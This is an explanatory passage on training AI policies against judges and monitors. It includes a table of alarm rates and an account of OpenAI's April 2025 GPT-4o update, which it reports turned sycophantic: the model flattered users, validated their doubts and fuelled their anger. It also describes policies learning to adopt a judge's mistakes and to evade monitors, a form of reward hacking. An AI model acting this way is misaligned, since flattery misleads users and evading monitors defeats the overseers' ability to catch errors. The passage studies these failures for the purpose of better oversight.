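Training the policy to set off fewer alarms spoils the alarm, even if a team is getting too many. Penalizing a committee's disagreement causes much the same problem. The quickest way for the policy to avoid alarms is to adopt the judge's mistakes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it, and that the monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will hold up.

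The table compares two ways to get rid of the alarms in the earlier example, where the policy and the judge each err on 10% of two-way choices and are both wrong on 6%.

| | Policy's error rate | Alarm rate | Policy errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 10% | 8% | 40% |
| Policy learns to match the judge | 10% | 0% | None |
| Policy learns from the third source's verdicts on the alarms | 6% | 4% | None |

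Retraining the policy to match the judge removes every alarm but doesn't make the policy more accurate, because it replaces the policy's own 4% of errors with the judge's 4%. Learning from the third source does reduce errors, so the labels for retraining should come from there.

Even then, retraining makes the alarm less useful. In the last row, the judge shares all the errors that are left, so every remaining alarm is false. (Real training would not remove every exposed error, so the decline would be slower.) This is another reason to reserve a judge for the alarm, since it can show whether the policy still has errors that the working judge misses. Once developers start retraining on the cases that the reserved judge flags, it becomes less useful too, and they need another.

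### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a conflict between evaluators when it prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers did not explicitly flag it, and none of the evaluations required for launch measured it.

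OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update on 24 and 25 April, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the process took about 24 hours.

The positive A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the tests and the training relied on similar user feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests looked at the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the problem because it can favour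 agreeable answers. If so, a policy that had learned to please users would also do well in the A/B tests.

The expert testers, by contrast, knew OpenAI's written principles for the model's behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and judged whole conversations against them. They resembled a judge kept out of training, except that they gave an impression rather than a score. A third source of evidence could have settled the conflict before launch. For example, OpenAI could have shown both versions of the model the same flawed plans and counted how often each one praised them.

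OpenAI has since changed its rules to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B tests look good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy and an optional early trial for some users. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already announced changes to training methods and standing instructions.

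The new rule gives the testers more weight, but one failure does not show how much weight is right. That also depends on how often testers have doubts about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI's account does not report.
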